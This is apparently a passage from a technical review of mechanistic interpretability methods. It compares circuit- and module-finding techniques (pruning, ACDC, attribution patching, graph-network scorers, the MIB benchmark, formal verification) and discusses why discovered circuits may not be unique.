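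Neural Sculpting makes the split visible by pruning and retraining:

1. Estimate how much the loss would change if each hidden unit were zero, remove the least important units, and retrain. Repeat for as long as accuracy holds, with smaller steps near the limit.
2. Do the same with edges, removing the smallest weights.
3. Within each layer, group units that have paths to similar sets of later units.
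4. Merge two groups in neighbouring layers if at least 90 per cent of the edges leaving one go to the other, and at least 90 per cent of the edges entering the other come from it.

Pruning units before edges helps when several parts of a function reuse one result. In a test where three units were enough to compute the shared result, pruning edges alone left more than three in use. Pruning units first reduced the layer to the expected size.

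For each function, Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials with different widths, depths and random starts. The method usually worked if the network had enough layers for every level of the function. It did worse when the smaller functions shared inputs or when few outputs used their results. On a task where the network classified two handwritten digits at once, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

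A harder task required converting two digits to binary and combining them in three Boolean functions. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found the two input modules reliably only in deeper networks. It rarely divided the middle layers correctly at any of the network depths tested.

Some of the failures on Boolean functions are debatable. The networks often computed the same function in another valid way, with a few more connections than the intended structure. Someone who didn't know the intended structure would have no reason to call this a mistake.

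### Navigation modules

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle looked for modules in small MLPs trained by reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions from rewards. The MLPs were trained on three tasks that involved moving around a grid. In two of them, one on a flat grid and one in three dimensions, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, it had to go to the correct one of two keys.

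They placed every neuron on a plane and penalised long connections during training:

penalty = λ Σ log((*d* − 0.95)|*w*| + 1)

Here *d* is the distance between two neurons, which is at least 1, *w* is the weight between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is smaller for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total. If *d* − 0.95 were 1, the penalty would be 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2, whereas an L1 penalty would be the same for both. The researchers also swapped the positions of neurons within a layer whenever this lowered the penalty. Later they removed the smallest weights and trained the rest without the penalty.

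To find modules, they started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise the modularity score *Q*. Used alone, it tended to split modules between layers. It also worked poorly with inputs that feed many neurons, so they left the inputs out at first and assigned them to groups afterwards. They then merged neighbouring groups whenever this raised the sum of two scores, one for how isolated the groups were and one for how closely they matched groups based on correlated activations.

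The resulting modules matched directions of movement. To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50.

| Network | Actions affected | Fall in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in three dimensions | forward and backward | 83% |
| Keys, strong penalty | up and down | 95% |
| Keys, weaker penalty | up and down | 91% |
| Keys, weaker penalty | left and right | 42% |

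These falls are less impressive than they look, because the modules include the output units for the actions. Large negative weights into the "up" and "down" outputs would suppress those actions whatever the rest of the module did. The obstacle tasks are more informative. Disabling a module there made the agent succeed less often but did not raise the share of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions.

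At the penalty where modules appeared, the success rate was 11.4 per cent lower on the flat obstacle task, 12.5 per cent lower in three dimensions and 0.8 per cent lower on the key task. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis, the researchers found a single module. The sparse graph still showed that the network relied heavily on the opponent's position, which would make the network vulnerable to an opponent that plays differently.

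Neither study had to specify the smaller tasks before finding modules. But each network had learned only one overall task, so whatever survived pruning probably served that task. A language model learns many behaviours, and pruning it for one of them requires choosing that behaviour first.

### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Neural Sculpting finds modules in the network left after repeated pruning and retraining, and the original network may have worked differently. A readable sparse network therefore shows one way to do a task, but showing that an ordinary network does it the same way takes further evidence.

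Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model alongside it. At every layer, a "bridge" translates activations from each model to the other. The training objective is for either model to continue from the other's translated activations and still make the dense model's predictions.

One test switched the sparse channel for quotation mark type from its double-mark value to its single-mark value, translated this change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" like "while True", had a weaker effect. These tests show that the dense model's output depends on directions related to the sparse channels, but not that the dense model computes those directions with the same circuit.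 Since training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, the tests provide little evidence about sparse models trained separately.

The separately trained models do tend to predict the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as high as between two dense models with different random initializations. This overlap could occur even if their circuits differed, so the shared failure on long lists is better evidence of a common mechanism, though only for one task.

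In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) directly compared circuits from dense and sparse versions of a transformer and found little overlap. They trained both versions to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then grouped each circuit's connections by layer and by the kinds of component they join. They compared the ten strongest groups from a dense model with those from a model with 75 per cent of its weights at zero. The overlap (shared groups divided by all groups on either list) was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. An apparent overlap of 0.666 between attention heads fell to 0.028 when they broke ties at random instead of by head number. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap between groups of connections was above the random average.

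Another option is to rewrite an existing model with sparse weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones and treat the coordinates between them as units. They rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. After they tuned the remaining weights, the rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about as many nonzero weights. The rewriting used less than 1 per cent as much text as training that model. But they tuned the weights to predict text well, not to match GPT-2, so the rewritten model may have drifted from the original. They also still choose each circuit by a task score.

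Compact circuits may not always require sparse weights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. This finding concerns MLP neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits also include attention and residual channels, so both results can hold.

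## Tests on transformers with a known circuit

Patil and colleagues could judge the modules they found because they had written the Boolean functions themselves. Researchers can do the same for circuits in transformers by choosing an algorithm and then making a network that carries it out. They can then score a search method by how much of the known circuit it finds.

### Planting a circuit

The algorithms are written in RASP, a small language whose operations each match something a transformer can do. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a RASP program into transformer weights without training. One program outputs, at every position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks. Tracr puts the marking in an MLP and the averaging in a later attention head, so the circuit runs from the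 token through the MLP and the head to the output.

Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so a method that works on compiled models might not work on trained models. For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to run the same programs in the same components as the compiled models. During training, they swapped a component's activation between two inputs and trained the model to output what the program would output if the matching variable were swapped. They also trained components outside the circuit to have no effect. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the resulting weights are closer to those of an ordinary model.

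These models lack much of what makes language models hard to study. Each one runs a single short program, so no component is used for a second task. Training the rest of the network to have no effect also rules out backup heads. The models have no normalisation layers and are small. The largest one in the tests by Tan and colleagues has 1,520 edges between components, while GPT-2 small has about 32,500.

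### Removing edges one at a time

An edge from component A to component B stands for the part of B's input that comes from A. ACDC, a search that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests each edge by intervention:

1. Start at the output and choose an edge leading into it.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. If this moves the output probabilities away from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
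4. Repeat for the remaining edges, working back towards the input.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which circuit it returns. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough for the task. ACDC removes the one it tests first, then keeps the other because the task now depends on it. The resulting circuit works, but the choice between the two edges is arbitrary.

### Estimating every effect from gradients

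ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once:

estimated effect = Σ (∂*M*/∂*a*_i) × *δ*_i

*M* is the score for the behaviour, such as a logit difference, *a*_i is one entry of a component's activation, and *δ*_i is how much patching would change that entry. Running the model on both prompts gives the changes. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges, using the change in what an edge carries and the derivative at the component that receives it.

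The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the rest of the network computes tanh(*a*), and patching would lower *a* from 3 to 0. At 3 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01, so the formula predicts a change of −0.03, but the true change is −0.995.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which measures how the slope itself changes:

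½ Σ *δ*_i *H*_ij *δ*_j, summed over *i* and *j*

Here *H*_ij is the second derivative of *M* with respect to *a*_i and *a*_j. They also split a large patch into several steps and recompute both terms at each one. In the tanh example, the extra term alone does not help much, but three steps do:

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| First-order | −0.03 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.12 |
| Second-order, three steps | −0.90 |
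| Exact patching | −0.995 |

Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched unit's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost unrelated to it. Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, larger than with no correction.

The next table shows their errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

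| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, choosing between two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction improves the estimates a lot on the name task but only a little on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubles the error because the patch is too big for a local approximation. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the name circuit, ranks 7th by true effect. The first-order estimate ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

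The compute required for the correction is harder to justify. Correcting the estimate for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which is more than the single forward pass needed to patch it exactly. Attribution patching takes little compute because all components share a backward pass, and the correction loses that advantage.

A more common remedy is EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted runs. One version interpolates between the two inputs, and another between the two sets of activations.

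### Learning what circuits look like

These searches start from scratch for each model and task. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on transformers with known circuits and applied it to new transformers. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its description of each node using the descriptions of the node's neighbours. In the version they selected, each node represents one of the transformer's edges, and two nodes are linked when one edge leads into the other.

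Six vectors describe each edge. Two hold the sending component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and two hold what the edge carries on those prompts. The other two hold the gradient at the receiving component and the same gradient translated back to the sender. The scoring network learns to give high scores to edges in the known circuits. Scoring edges in a new model requires the same six vectors but no new search.

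Tan and colleagues had few suitable examples. Of the 84 InterpBench cases based on RASP programs, 48 duplicated the circuit of another case. They tried to train 30 more transformers from a separate collection of programs, but 21 did not reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile. This left 25 cases for training and 16 for testing. The training cases formed only seven groups of related programs, and no test case was related to a training case.

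The main score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. On ten fixed circuit sizes, the graph network's median AUROC was 0.946. The median fell to 0.926 when the edges could not exchange information, so the graph structure seems to help a little.

When circuits are small, a method can have an AUROC near 0.95 and still select mostly wrong edges. Suppose a model has 262 edges, of which 15 are in the circuit, and 13 wrong edges rank above all 15. The AUROC is still 0.95, but a circuit made of the top 15 edges contains only two right ones. The next table therefore includes precision, the share of selected edges that are right, and recall, the share of right edges that are selected, both for circuits no larger than the true one. The AUROC in the table uses every possible threshold. Tan and colleagues chose the graph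 network's design separately for this test.

| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| Graph network, no exchange between edges | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The older methods do better on every measure, although they are not trained on known circuits. Some of the other designs also transferred poorly to the test cases. One scored 0.931 in cross-validation on the training cases, close to the best of the 46 designs, but its median on the test cases was 0.816. The test models can be much larger than the training models, which had at most 262 edges. Tan and colleagues present the study as preliminary and have not tried the network on a natural language model.

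### Scoring circuits in natural models

In natural models nobody knows the true circuit, so benchmarks measure behaviour instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on four language models and four kinds of task: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They rank a model's edges with each method, keep the top share *k*, and replace everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is

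*f* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_model − *m*_empty)

where *m* is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

Two areas summarize the plot of *f* against *k*. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do well on the task. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

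Circuits with up to a tenth of the edges have little effect on either score, because they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. The measured sizes jump from half the edges to all of them. A ranking that recovers nothing until every edge is included therefore gets a CMD of 0.5 from the first half of the axis and 0.25 from the sloping line across the second half. The total is 0.75, which is about what random rankings scored.

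The benchmark also includes one model with a planted circuit for the name task, so the two kinds of score can be compared.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small, names | CMD, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | CMD, Llama-3.1-8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
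| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs does best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit. They suggest this is partly because exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

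Methods rank differently when scored on finding planted edges than when scored on faithfulness in natural models. Information flow routes uses no intervention and keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. It found the planted edges as well as EAP-IG on inputs did, but its circuits in natural models were much less faithful. One planted circuit is not enough to tell which score is more reliable.

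A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a variable, such as the carried digit in addition, inside an activation vector. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from interventions, did best. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than single coordinates of the vector.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later public competition on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods. Mondorf and colleagues got the highest CPR scores by averaging three kinds of EAP with a learned mask, but they submitted results for only three combinations of model and task. On the name task with GPT-2 small, their method scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs.

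Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. They recalculated the EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign, then chose the rest by solving an optimisation problem. Their CMD on the name task was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, it was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues list no score on the planted circuit for any submission, so it is unclear whether the methods that improved faithfulness also recover that circuit better.

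### Several circuits for one task

Comparing a discovered circuit with the true one makes sense only if the task has a single true circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that language models generally have many circuits for the same task. They searched GPT-2 small for name circuits by learning an on-off switch for every edge and setting switched-off edges to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

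The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and always chose the right name, but they shared only 96 edges. Despite the penalty, that is still about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share.

The two circuits are probably not two complete mechanisms running side by side. When Chen and colleagues switched off the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still on. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is off.

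They also ran 20 searches from different random starts without the penalty. The circuits averaged 987 edges. Only 20 edges appeared in all of them, and together they used 6,560 different edges. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them and would cover about 15,000 edges in total, so the searches clearly favour some edges over others.

By intersecting circuits, Chen and colleagues found three edges that produce the right name 86.7 per cent of the time on their own. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a type of head that makes names less likely. Because nothing reaches its queries or keys, it must spread its attention evenly, so it should make a name less likely the more often the name appears. The giver's name appears twice,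 which would leave the recipient's name more likely. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

Chen and colleagues point out that none of the three edges is indispensable on its own, since removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and new searches that could not use these edges found no circuit above 80 per cent on the full task. Searches without these edges did find accurate circuits when the names always came in the same order, but a circuit can then succeed by always outputting the first name, or always the second, without detecting any repetition.

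How closely a circuit has to match the model also affects how much the circuits vary. With another mask-learning method, the least similar pair of name circuits shared 6 per cent of all the edges found in either circuit when the search rewarded only the right name, and 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. ACDC was fairly stable too. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested heads within a layer, the circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run.

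Some variety in the circuits found is inevitable, because different sets of edges can have the same effect. If three edges add 1, 2 and 3 to the logit difference, keeping only the third gives the same result as keeping the first two. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming the edges' contributions are roughly additive. With tens of thousands of edges, a huge number of subsets have nearly equal sums, and small differences between those sums do not change which answer has the higher logit.

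Agreement between repeated searches can also be misleading. Sheng and Fu repeated their search on a single proof-predicting transformer, and the groups of connections it selected overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the network with 75 per cent of its weights at zero, random groups of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so most of the agreement came from the size of the groups.

The evidence from removing components is stronger. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components that the circuits for the individual rules lacked. Removing these components from the full sparse network cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94.0 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher. Whether or not the circuit is unique, those components matter more for combining rules than for applying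 them individually.

### What stricter tests rule out

Even testing every possible input would not guarantee a single answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six units. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1.

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₂ |
| 2 and 3 | *x*₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
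| 6 | always 0 |

Units 2 and 3 cancel, as do units 4 and 5, so the output is always *x*₂. With the other units at zero, unit 1 alone gives the right output on every input. So do units 2 and 4 together, and units 3 and 5 together. These three circuits share no units, and all are perfectly faithful.

Requiring a small circuit narrows the choice, but "minimal" has several meanings:

| Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
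|---|---|
| Removing at least one of its units breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Removing any one unit breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Removing any group of units breaks it | 2, 4 |
| No working circuit is smaller | 1 |

A search that removes one unit at a time can get stuck at units 1, 2 and 3, because removing either 2 or 3 alone spoils the cancellation.

A stricter test would give each unit outside the circuit a value from a separately chosen input. A circuit of unit 1 alone then fails, because unit 2 can be 1 while unit 3 is 0. Every unit that ever changes must be in the circuit, so the only minimal circuit is units 1 to 5. This makes the circuit unique, but only by including pairs that cancel in every normal run. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial masks are strict in a similar way.

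Hadad and colleagues applied tests of this kind to small image classifiers. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checked whether the two gave nearly the same output for every image within a small distance of the chosen images. On handwritten digits, only 19 per cent of the circuits that had passed an ordinary test on sampled images also passed this check. Across four sets of images, the figure ranged from 9.5 to 46.5 per cent.

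Building the proof into the search raised this to 100 per cent by design. The digit circuits grew from about 13 neurons to 16, and each search took around ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against every set of values that the units outside the circuit could take on inputs in such a region. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with those units fixed at zero or at their averages passed this test.

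The simple one-at-a-time search provably avoids the trap above if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. Combining the two guarantees ensures that added parts cannot break the circuit when the units outside it may take any mixture of values from different inputs. Even then, more than one circuit may qualify. Current verifiers cannot handle large language models, so nobody can yet run these checks on GPT-2's name circuit.

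### No scores for methods that use only the weights

None of the methods scored in the studies by Mueller, Arad or Tan and their colleagues works from the weights alone. The closest, which Tan and colleagues adapted from PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, describes each edge only by features calculated from the weights. Its median AUROC was 0.950 on the ten fixed circuit sizes. But it learns to score those features by running the model on task prompts and trying to preserve the output. Tan and colleagues also mention earlier work that recovers whole RASP programs from Tracr's compiled weights, but that is a different test from ranking edges.

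InterpBench would suit a search of the weights well. Because its models have no normalisation layers, the product of the sender's output matrix and the receiver's input matrix describes each edge exactly. A researcher could rank all the edges by composition score and compare the ranking with the planted circuit, without specifying a task, since each model has only one. On the natural models in MIB, the same approach would rank Llama's edges the same way for arithmetic, names and science questions.
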